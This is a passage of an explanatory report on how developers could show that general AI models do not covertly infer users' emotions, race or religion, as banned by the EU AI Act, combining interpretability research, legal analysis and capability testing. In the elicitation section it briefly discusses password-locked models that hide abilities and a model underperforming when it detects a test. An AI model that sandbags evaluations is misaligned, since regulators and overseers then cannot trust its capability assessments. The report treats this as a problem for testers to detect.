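# Can Developers Show That a General AI Model Does Not Covertly Make Prohibited Inferences?

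## What it means for a model to infer something without being asked

General AI models are programs trained on very large collections of text, and often sound and images, that can do many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code, transcribing calls and describing photographs. Most people use them through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. While computing a reply, such a model also estimates things about the user, including their nationality, gender, age, religion and mood, often without being asked. European law bans some of these inferences in some settings, so a developer may have to show a regulator that its model does not make them, which requires a clear idea of what counts as making an inference.

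*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro. The user named neither a country nor a second currency, so the model assumed that the user was French. Had the user mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, the model would have assumed Japan. The assumption may well be wrong, since tourists talk about the Eiffel Tower too, but the model has still made an inference that the user didn't ask for.

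### From words to activations

Developers know the arithmetic a model performs, but they did not write a rule that leads it from the Eiffel Tower to the euro. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, models learn their own strategies from data, and their developers do not understand how they do most of what they do.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists one layer at a time, and the model uses the final version to compute which token should come next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "activations" for the numbers between the input words and the output words.

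Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "rate" can take in information from the list for "Tower" several words earlier. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and often supplies facts the model has learned. Both parts add to the existing numbers rather than overwriting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes the activations after any layer as the starting numbers plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

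In the example, an early layer might add information about France at the word "Tower", attention might carry it to the end of the question, and later layers might convert it into "euro". That route is a plausible sketch, but researchers have observed a similar one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" through an internal step that represented Texas, and the researchers could see and manipulate that step.

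Researchers look for a concept such as "Texas" or "French" as a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list of thousands of activations, because usually no single activation represents it. To measure how strongly the pattern is present, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the pattern and add up the results. Suppose a list has just three activations, (2, 0, 1), and the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding the direction to the activations gives (2.6, 0, 1.8) and raises the score to 3. If the model uses this direction to represent "French", its answers should become more French.

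One way to find directions is to average activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some cleaning, this gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

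Directions only approximate how models encode concepts. Barez and colleagues list concepts that models encode in curved or scattered forms, and warn that a working direction may be only one of several places where a model encodes the same concept. A developer who finds and deletes one "French" direction therefore has not shown that the model has no other encoding of "French".

### Voices and pictures

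Most models that accept sound or images rely on an encoder, a separate network already trained to turn recordings or pictures into lists of numbers. A connector then converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens. Some newer models have no encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small. Gemma cuts sound into 40-millisecond windows and images into squares 48 pixels wide, and one multiplication step turns each piece into a list of 3,840 numbers. These lists then pass through the same 48 layers as words.

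A user who speaks the exchange-rate question therefore gives the model their voice as well as their words. Harwath and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of the first 12 layers of Gemma and Inkling. The classifiers identified the speaker's emotion correctly 67% of the time for Gemma and 70% for Inkling, compared with 35% for classifiers using basic frequency measurements of the sound. They identified the speaker about 85% of the time with either model, while those using the frequency measurements almost never did.

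Gemma's early layers seem to process a voice in much the same way whatever the model is asked to do. In the same study, Gemma received 1,000 recordings of speech with a neutral text, then with an instruction to transcribe, and then with an instruction to recognise the emotion. Through the first 12 layers, the activations for the speech barely changed, scoring well above 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure. The score covers the activations as a whole, so it could miss a small change in whatever part carries emotion.

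### Decodable, represented, used, stated

People who say that a model "infers" a user's country may mean any of four things. The country may be decodable, meaning that an analyst with access to the activations can recover it with a suitable tool, such as a probe (a small classifier trained for the purpose). The model may represent the country, meaning that it has computed it as a distinct quantity, in a form later layers can read, and would compute the same quantity from a French postcode. The model may use that representation, so that without it the answer would not have been in euros. Finally, the output may state the country, with a phrase like "since you live in France", though it does not in the example.

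Decodability is the weakest of the four. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, a model's activations follow from its input and can hold no information that the input lacked. When the input contains the words "Eiffel Tower", an analyst's tool may connect those words with France whether or not the model did. Viegas (2024) raised this problem in a talk on chatbots, using the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" If a probe classifies the user as wealthy, it may have found the model's estimate of the person or only the word's association with wealth. In the Eiffel Tower case, Choi and colleagues note that the model would also name Paris if asked for "the capital", but simple association with the tower would produce the same answer. Their question about where to renew a driving licence is a better test.

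High accuracy does not prove that a classifier detects what it was trained to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker did not express it. On new examples, it chose correctly among 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with under 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that triggered it most strongly had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data.

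Holding the words nearly constant while changing what they mean gives better evidence of representation. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Early layers show no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" direction becomes much stronger at the dangerous dose, although nothing in the message expresses fear. This is plainly more than word association. Sofroniew and colleagues read it as an assessment of the situation. It is not an estimate that the user is terrified, since the user is cheerful. They also found separate directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and for that of the other party, so anyone who finds an emotion in a model's activations still has to establish whose it is.

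A model's activations can also contain information without it affecting the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a model had answered wrongly, and a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this and the reverse in image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes easily read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the prediction, though probes recovered little. So a probe's failure to find an inference does not show that the model isn't making it.

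Showing that a model uses an inference requires intervening in its internal processing. Choi and colleagues identified 14 neurons (single units inside the network) in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that were influential when the model took a user to be French. They strengthened these neurons while the model processed a user's self-description, then had it fill in a mock Wikipedia biography of that user. The more they strengthened the neurons, the more probable "France" became in the country field.

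A model can use an inference without stating it, and sometimes the result is odd enough for people to notice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Anthropic researchers applied a tool that puts activations into words, and its output suggested the model had assumed that the user's first language was Russian. Dubach adds, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, that the message mentioned vodka, but that the assumption appeared in the activations before that word and remained when "champagne" replaced it. The cause was faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

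In these cases, an inference is "covert" if the model formed or used it without disclosing it, whether or not there was any intent to hide it. The euro answer is covert in this sense, but it is also helpful, and most users in France would be annoyed by an answer in another currency. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is acceptable if a fully informed user would endorse it. An assistant that gives sloppier answers to users it infers are novices would fail this test.

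### Why training produces such inferences

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. What comes next depends heavily on who wrote the text and their state of mind. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a frustrated customer, who will phrase a reply differently from a satisfied one. A model that detects the frustration predicts the reply better, and training strengthens whatever improves prediction. This doesn't require anyone to label the text by emotion or nationality.

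Later, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, in part by rewarding responses that human judges prefer. Choi and colleagues argue that this also encourages the model to infer who its users are. People tend to prefer answers that suit them, and a model can tailor its answers better if it has an estimate of who they are.

### Overlearning

This phenomenon predates chat assistants. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small models to predict one attribute each, such as the gender of a face. They then trained a second classifier to predict a different attribute from the activations in each model's last layer before the output. They found that the models had learned attributes that were not part of their task, and called this overlearning. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

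| What the model learned to predict | What the activations revealed | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 62% | 43% |
| Gender, from a face (second dataset) | Which of 500 people it was | 34% | 1% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 38% | 7% |
| Score of a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 33% | 16% |
| Whether a patient's mortality index is above zero | Age, in nine bands | 33% | 16% |
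| Whether a scene is indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 31% | 1% |
| Identity, from a face | Whether two faces came from one photo | 88% | 69% |

Song and Shmatikov found only a weak statistical link between task and attribute wherever they measured it, so a correlation in the data, such as most of the women being of one race, is unlikely to explain the result. They also trained the gender model four times, each time on faces of a different single race. Even then, they could recover race from its activations on mixed test images with 61% to 62% accuracy, practically the same as before. When they tried to suppress the attributes during training, either much of the information remained or the model became worse at its actual task.

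The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to disclose their purposes for collecting personal data. Song and Shmatikov argued that learning as such cannot be a regulated purpose, because nobody can determine everything a trained model has learned. They concluded that regulators should focus on how people apply models, and accept that the models may still recognise sensitive attributes.

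The evidence supports the first half of that advice better than the second. All seven results concern what can be decoded from a model's activations, and they make it very hard for a developer to claim that those activations contain no trace of race. But the gender model could output only a gender, and the experiments did not test whether race influenced that output. A developer might still be able to support the claim that race does not change the output.

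## What the law prohibits and what would have to be shown

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI products and their use, bans certain practices, two of which involve inferences about people. Point (f) covers systems that infer emotions at work or in education. Point (g) covers systems that infer race, religion and a few other sensitive attributes from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

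Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for violating the newest bans in Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to points (f) and (g). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €700,000.

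Both bans are short, and most of the detail comes from non-binding guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains. *Prohibited practices*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, one of Germany's regulators, adds that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines are a good indication of what regulators will do, but a court may disagree with them.

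### Emotions at work and in education

Point (f) applies only if four conditions are met. The system must infer a person's emotions, it must do so in a workplace or an educational institution, and its purpose must be neither medical nor related to safety. Someone must also place the system on the market, put it into service to make such inferences, or use it. Because the ban covers both supply and use, it binds both the provider, which places the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

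The European Commission reads "emotion" broadly, so a supplier cannot escape the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Pain and tiredness do not count because they are physical states. A visible expression does not count either, as long as the system infers no emotion from it. For example, a broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but if the software concludes from the smiles that a newsreader is happy, it has inferred an emotion.

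Point (f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission adds that limit to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only systems that work from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits, whether or not the data identify the person. Under this reading, the ban covers inferring emotion from typing rhythm but not from the content of a text. If an employee writes "I have asked for this three times" to a company chatbot, the chatbot may infer frustration from the words but not from how fast the employee typed them. A court could refuse to add a limit that the legislators left out of point (f), and the ban would then also cover inferring emotion from the words.

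The guidelines treat almost any place where people do their work as a workplace, including cars, shops and video calls, and extend the ban to job applicants. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with them, but not in its employees' voices. The European Commission also lists systems that monitor a team's emotional tone from voices and faces on video calls as prohibited, even though they are typically used to prevent conflict. In education, an online language course may infer a learner's emotions unless a school requires its students to take the course.

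The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. An employer may measure an employee's anxiety only where the anxiety creates a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines, and may not use the results to judge the employee's performance. The exception does not let an employer look for burnout or depression, or monitor general stress.

The Commission tolerates systems that infer employees' emotions in two other situations. First, a call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, provided that the personnel department never sees the results and they cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Second, cameras that look for aggressive visitors at a football stadium will incidentally pick up the security guards too. The Commission accepts that deployers cannot completely avoid this, and places such systems outside the ban because their main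 objective is not to assess staff. Deployers must still use safeguards and make sure that the guards are not disadvantaged as a result. Neither allowance appears in the article, so both are less secure than the medical and safety exception.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed start date for those duties. Deployers must also tell people that such a system is operating. The European Commission (2026) warns in its transparency guidelines that this notice does not make a prohibited use lawful, so an employer that breaches point (f) is still in breach if it discloses the system in a meeting invitation.

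### Race, religion and other sensitive attributes

Point (g) applies beyond work and education. It covers anyone who supplies or uses a system that sorts individual people into categories based on their biometric data in order to deduce or infer an attribute on a closed list: race, religion or philosophical belief, political views, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

The list in point (g) does not include nationality, age or gender. The law firm Hogan Lovells, commenting on the draft high-risk guidelines, notes that assigning an age or gender to a customer from biometric data does not even make a system high-risk. An assistant that labels two speakers "man" and "woman" by their voices therefore does not breach point (g). The model that took a user for French because of the Eiffel Tower is also outside point (g), both because it worked from text and because it inferred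 a nationality.

The European Commission gives several borderline examples. A system that claims to deduce race from a voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. Inferring religion from faces or tattoos is also illegal, but scarves and crosses are not biometric data. This distinction is hard to apply to a general model that receives a whole photograph. If the model infers that a person wearing a cross is Christian, the developer would have to establish whether it relied on the cross or on the face.

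Point (g) does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that they represent every ethnic group. The Act's definition also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A filter that analyses a shopper's face to show how a product would look on it may qualify for this exclusion. Targeting political adverts at people whose photographs suggest a certain political orientation does not qualify, because it is not technically necessary.

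According to the guidelines, the ban covers only systems whose objective is to infer a listed attribute, which helps the developer of a general model. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier encoded race although nobody had trained it to, and it would be hard to call that its objective. But under another passage of the guidelines, it also matters whether individual categorisation is the "purpose or outcome", so a developer whose system regularly labels people by race could not rely on good intentions alone.

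### What the provider of a general system owes

The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as single-purpose products. Under the guidelines, providers must not supply systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. The word "behave" covers a system that does something prohibited without its user asking. The European Commission also expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against such behaviour and misuse, as far as the misuse is foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate.

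The Commission then relaxes this duty for bans that depend on a very specific purpose, including points (f) and (g). Its example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. The provider may not know whether a customer will use it in a workplace, or whether the medical or safety exception applies. It may exclude the prohibited use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions. It must act if it learns that a particular customer is misusing the system, but general monitoring of customers would be excessive. A provider that runs the system on its own platform is more likely to learn of misuse.

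However, under a footnote in the guidelines, the point (f) condition that a system infers emotions also covers, at the moment of sale, technology "capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, this would let a regulator act against a product because of what it could do. But the Commission's example of a lawful general-purpose system has this capability. The footnote and the example are consistent if the footnote concerns products sold for workplaces or schools, where all the other conditions are already met. A general chatbot that can infer emotions from a user's voice would then be legal to sell, while the same model inside a product for managing staff might not be.

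Terms of use also lose their value when the provider's other material contradicts them. Under the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines, a provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or advertising still has a high-risk system. The draft does not deal with the bans, but it would be strange if a disclaimer that the provider contradicts elsewhere counted for more when the practice is illegal.

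### When the inference stays inside the model

A model might compute a speaker's emotion without any output ever reflecting it. This may be common, since Harwath and colleagues trained classifiers that could often recover a speaker's emotion from Gemma's activations. If the computation alone counted as an inference in the legal sense, an office that used such a model for dictation might be breaking the law.

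There is a serious argument that an internal estimate counts as a prohibited inference even if the system never reports it. Both bans concern systems that "infer" something, and neither is limited to inferences that the system reports. The guidelines describe inferring as deducing information through analytical and other processes of the system itself, which fairly describes an internal estimate. Emotion recognition is banned partly because it intrudes on privacy and freedom of thought, and people can feel intruded upon even when a system does not disclose its conclusions.

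Under EU data protection law, data that reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly, through comparison or deduction, get the same special protection as data that state it. The Court of Justice held this in 2022 in a case about a Lithuanian law that required the director of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, which an authority then published online (C-184/20). The declaration included the name of the director's partner, from which a reader could work out the director's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court added that this protection does not depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. Under that case law, a developer could not defend itself by saying that it never wanted the information.

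But the two judgments decide which data need special protection under the GDPR, not when a machine has made an inference. The GDPR also allows companies to process sensitive data on several grounds, including explicit consent, whereas an employee's consent does not lift the AI Act's ban. Reading "sensitive data" broadly therefore leads to more safeguards, while reading "infer" just as broadly would outlaw products.

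Both sides can use the Act's definition of an AI system. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which may be, for example, decisions, recommendations, content or predictions. A strict regulator could argue that "infer" plainly refers to what happens inside the machine. A provider could reply that the machine infers how to produce an output, so an estimate that contributes to no output is not part of the inference.

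The provider's reading fits the guidelines better. The Commission allows general-purpose systems that can infer emotions onto the market, tolerates incidental inferences about stadium guards, and lets call centres use emotion recognition in training if the results cannot hurt the employee. In each case it looks at what people do with the inference, and it gives no example of a breach in which the inference never left the system. So it is unlikely to be a breach just because an analyst can decode the information from the activations. The provider's argument fails, however, once the inference changes an answer, even if the answer never mentions an emotion.

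Access to the activations is a further complication. An employer that uses an assistant over the internet sees only its answers, but one that runs a downloadable model on its own computers could train a probe on the activations and read its employees' moods directly from them. That use would plainly be illegal, and a provider that sold the model for use in meetings would have to consider how easily a customer could do this.

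Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses a similar problem. It explains how a developer can show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The Board accepts that a model's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, can contain personal data even though nobody can read the data there directly. For the model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts data about people in the training set from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or not. The assessment must include all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

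The Board expects authorities to examine how the developer selected and prepared the data and trained the model, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documentation does not convince the authority that the measures worked, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Opinion protects people whose data was used in training, not people who talk to the finished model, so it does not govern unasked inferences. It is still a useful precedent for proving a negative about a model, because the developer must show that the likelihood is insignificant, not zero, given the tools someone could realistically use.

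The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would go further by letting developers process leftover sensitive data in training sets and models if they took measures to avoid collecting such data and removed what they found. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from producing outputs or reaching third parties. That would be close to a rule that sensitive information may stay in a model as long as it has no effect outside it. The proposal would not change the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act.

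### What the ban on intimate deepfakes adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but left points (f) and (g) unchanged, and data protection law continues to apply alongside them. The regulation also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.

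For these bans, the legislators spelled out when a provider is responsible for what a general system can do. A provider is responsible if it intended the system to produce such material. It is also responsible if the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making such material, so generating such an image by accident is not a violation.

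The explanatory part of the regulation says that developers may continue to build the technical capability. It lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

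This test does not apply to emotions or sensitive attributes, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. Lawyers will compare the old and new bans anyway. A provider can argue that legislators reopened Article 5, wrote capabilities into the deepfake rule, and chose not to do so for emotion recognition, so a capability alone cannot breach point (f). A regulator can answer that point (f) has no clause on safeguards either, so even good safeguards are no defence once a system has inferred an employee's emotion. Both arguments seem sound, and they are compatible. Together they would make point (f) more lenient than the deepfake rule on a system's capabilities but stricter on its actual behaviour.

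A regulator who asks for "effective and verifiable measures" against emotion recognition will probably want the kind of evidence that the deepfake rule describes. That evidence is easier to produce for deepfakes because anyone can see from the output that a safeguard has failed, whereas a reply that depends on a user's tone of voice may look ordinary.

The 2026 amendments also affect testing. To test whether a model treats people differently by religion, a developer may need data from people whose religion it knows, and the GDPR restricts such data. A new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system or model to process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights. The developer must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it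 has corrected the bias. The article clearly helps developers test whether religion changes a model's answers. It is less clear whether it covers testing whether the model merely encodes religion, since an encoding that changes nothing is hard to describe as a bias.

### Four claims about a meeting assistant

An employer in the EU might want a voice assistant to write the minutes of staff meetings, list who agreed to do what, and answer questions about the discussion afterwards. The assistant runs on a general model that takes in sound directly. Nobody has asked it to assess anyone's mood.

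Most conditions of point (f) are already met. The meeting is in a workplace setting, the people in it are employees, the input includes their voices, and the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety. The remaining question is whether the assistant infers emotions, and its provider could try to make any of four claims about that.

| Claim | What the provider says about the assistant |
|---|---|
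| Inability | It cannot tell emotions from voices, even when someone asks it to. |
| Non-occurrence | It does not estimate emotions from voices unless someone asks. |
| Non-use | If it does form such estimates, they do not change the minutes or answers. |
| Safeguard | As supplied, it prevents the employer from using it to learn employees' emotions from their voices, whatever the model can do. |

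The law clearly calls for the safeguard claim when a company sells an assistant for staff meetings. The provider can foresee that after a tense meeting, a manager may well ask the assistant who sounded annoyed. The provider also cannot rely on its terms of use, because the Commission accepts those from providers who cannot know the context, and this provider knows the assistant is for staff meetings. If an employer instead connects an ordinary chatbot to its meetings on its own initiative, the chatbot's provider can rely more heavily on its terms, and the employer, as the deployer, must make sure that its own use is legal.

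Blocking questions about mood is not enough, however. Suppose an employee, Ana, says "Fine, I'll do it" in a sharp voice, and the minutes record that she agreed with some irritation. If the model relied on her tone, it has inferred an employee's emotion from biometric data and given it to her employer in writing. If Ana had instead said "Fine, but I'm fed up with always getting this job", the model could have written the same sentence from her words alone, which the Commission's reading allows. The minutes would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the model had made a prohibited inference.

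The effect can also be invisible, since the assistant might leave Ana's objection out of the minutes because she sounded angry, without mentioning anger. The provider therefore probably needs the non-use claim as well, at least for emotions inferred from voices. The provider might argue that any inference about Ana is incidental, as with the stadium guards. But the stadium cameras are there to watch visitors, whereas everyone in a staff meeting is an employee. Even if the inference were incidental, the Commission requires that such inferences do not harm employees.

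The non-occurrence claim is necessary only if a court decides that an estimate counts as an inference even when it never affects an output. That reading is less likely, but a cautious provider cannot rule it out. The law would require the inability claim only if the footnote about capable technology is read literally. Proving inability would satisfy a regulator on every reading, but few providers of models that take in sound directly will be able to do so if the results from Gemma and Inkling are typical.

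Point (g) has similar implications for the same assistant. The provider needs safeguards against a manager who asks which speakers sound as if they belong to a certain race or religion. It should also be able to show that the assistant does not sort speakers by such attributes on its own and treat them differently as a result, for example by recording less of what some of them say. If the model only encodes a speaker's race while it transcribes, the provider can argue that categorising people was never the system's objective. This defence is stronger than the one for emotions, because the Commission expressly limits point (g) to systems with that objective.

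## Testing whether the model can make the inference when asked

The inability claim is the strongest of the four and the easiest to refute, because one set of recordings on which the model reliably identifies emotions would disprove it. To support the claim, a developer has to try hard to get the model to make the inference and fail. This effort, which researchers call elicitation, goes in steps from asking plainly to retraining the model, because models often fail at an early step for reasons other than inability.

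### Choosing the recordings and pictures

The developer first needs inputs with known labels, such as recordings marked "angry" or "neutral". For the meeting assistant, nobody should be able to guess the labels from the words, because the Commission's reading of point (f) allows inferences from words alone. Popular datasets often don't meet this requirement. In eNTERFACE'05, speakers express six emotions through sentences written to convey them. Jing and Laban (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 on this dataset in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. Given only the transcripts, the model identified 81% to 85% of the emotions, depending on the prompt. Given the recordings as well, it identified 87% to 91%, so the words alone could account for most of its success. A better test uses recordings of actors speaking the same neutral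 sentence in several emotions.

Photographs raise the same problem, since clothing and background are not biometric data. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked models to sort faces into seven racial groups, both in tightly cropped photographs and in versions that showed the surroundings. Showing the surroundings raised one model's accuracy by 14 percentage points and another's by 10. Tight crops are therefore closer to what point (g) covers.

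The inputs must also contain something to detect. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found that many clips in MELD, a widely used dataset of lines from the television series *Friends*, were cut so short that speech recognition software returned no words. Failure on such a clip does not show that a model cannot recognize anger. Before running the test, the developer should check that human listeners agree on the emotion in each recording.

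The score then needs a baseline. About 48% of MELD's test lines are neutral, so a model that always answers "neutral" would get that score, although there are seven possible answers. A small test also makes the score less certain. If a model correctly labels 53% of a test set of 200 recordings, half angry and half neutral, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so its true accuracy could be as high as 60%. With 5,000 recordings, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points.

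New recordings are better for testing than published ones, because a model may have seen the published ones in training. *Reading Smiles* (2025) raises this concern about AffectNet, a large collection of labelled facial expressions. If the model has seen the answers, a high score may reflect memory rather than inference. A low score despite that exposure is stronger evidence that the model cannot make the inference.

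### From asking to retraining

The tester starts by asking directly, for example "Which of these six emotions does the speaker express?" A model that doesn't give the right answer may still be able to make the inference. It may have declined, misunderstood the labels or answered in a form that the scoring software could not read. Jing and Laban had to discard 14% to 16% of GPT-audio's responses on one dataset because of their form. They also dropped a test that used sound alone because another model, GLM-4-Voice, could not produce usable labels. The tester therefore needs to count refusals, unusable answers and wrong answers separately.

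Next, the tester rephrases the request. Jing and Laban compared a short prompt with a longer one that described each emotion and explained what to do when words and voice conflict. The longer prompt raised GPT-audio's accuracy from 87% to 91% on eNTERFACE'05 but lowered it from 58% to 54% on MELD. Since the best wording can vary by dataset, the tester should try many wordings and report the best result. It also helps to change the task, for example by asking which of two speakers sounds angrier. If dozens of phrasings fail, an ordinary manager is unlikely to happen upon one that works, but a determined manager still might find one.

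The third step is to put labelled examples in the prompt. This mainly helps when the model has the ability but the instructions don't make the task clear. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), GPT-4o had to choose the word that best described the expression in photographs of people's eyes. Ten examples raised its score only from 89% to 91%, because the task was already clear. If examples don't help a model that fails the test, an unclear task is less likely to be the reason, but the model may still have learned in training to avoid such judgements.

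The last step is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled recordings. This can overcome a learned habit of declining, which prompting often cannot do. If the model still does no better than guessing after competent fine-tuning on good data, the developer has the best evidence of inability that elicitation can provide.

Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. Watawana and colleagues joined the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to a small text model from Meta and trained the combination on about 4,400 recordings at a time. Neither part was built to recognise emotions, but the combined model identified the emotion from the voice alone in 70% of recordings of speakers it had not heard before. Always choosing the most common of the four emotion labels would have scored 31%. *FaceLLM*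 (2025) likewise found that a general model trained further on faces beat untuned models at estimating race and recognising expressions.

A tester can partly distinguish an ability the model already had from one it learned during the test by counting the fine-tuning examples needed. If 20 examples greatly improve the model's performance, it probably had the ability already, but if it needs thousands, it may have learned the ability from them. The distinction hardly matters for downloadable models, because an employer can fine-tune them too.

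### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers have measured how well these steps work by trying them on models built to hide a known ability. A "password-locked" model performs a task well when the prompt contains a secret password and badly otherwise. Testers then try to recover the full performance without the password.

Prompting recovered hidden abilities on some multiple-choice tests but failed on harder tasks such as writing code, especially when the researchers had used a stronger locking method. Fine-tuning was much more reliable, and a handful of good examples often restored most of the performance.

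A developer who has only tried prompts has therefore not done enough to claim that the model is unable to make the inference. However, these experiments used written tasks, and a similarly small number of examples might not recover an ability to detect anger in a voice. The experiments also tested abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden, whereas a commercial model is more likely to have learned to decline, or to underperform when it detects a test.

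### Emotion from voices

Watawana and colleagues asked five general models to identify emotions from recordings alone, without fine-tuning them for the task. IEMOCAP contains recordings of actors in conversation, and the test on it used four emotions, while MELD has seven. The last two rows give scores that can be reached without the audio.

| Model | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 76% | 59% |
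| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 67% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 48% | 55% |
| Phi4-Multimodal | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma3-27b, reading the transcript | 55% | 57% |
| Always the most common label | 31% | 48% |

The IEMOCAP results rule out the inability claim for at least the first three models. These models had no transcript, yet they did much better than a capable model that read one. They could have recognized some words in the audio, but the words alone don't seem to carry enough information to explain the scores.

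Hearing the speaker seems to help little on MELD. Jing and Laban found that GPT-audio-1.5 correctly labelled the emotion in 60% to 61% of the lines from transcripts alone, and in 54% to 58% when it also had the recordings. In *AHELM* (2025), GPT-4o Audio scored 50% on MELD, compared with 54% to 57% for systems that transcribed the speech and gave GPT-4o only the text. A provider might cite such results as evidence that its model cannot recognise emotion from a speaker's voice.

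That would be a mistake, because an average can hide individual successes. Jing and Laban found that when words and voice in MELD pointed to different emotions, the recording corrected the model's answer where the transcript was misleading in almost a quarter of cases. In other cases, it must have turned right answers into wrong ones. The model was clearly using the voice, and the cases where the voice helped resemble Ana's sharp "Fine, I'll do it".

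### Emotion from faces

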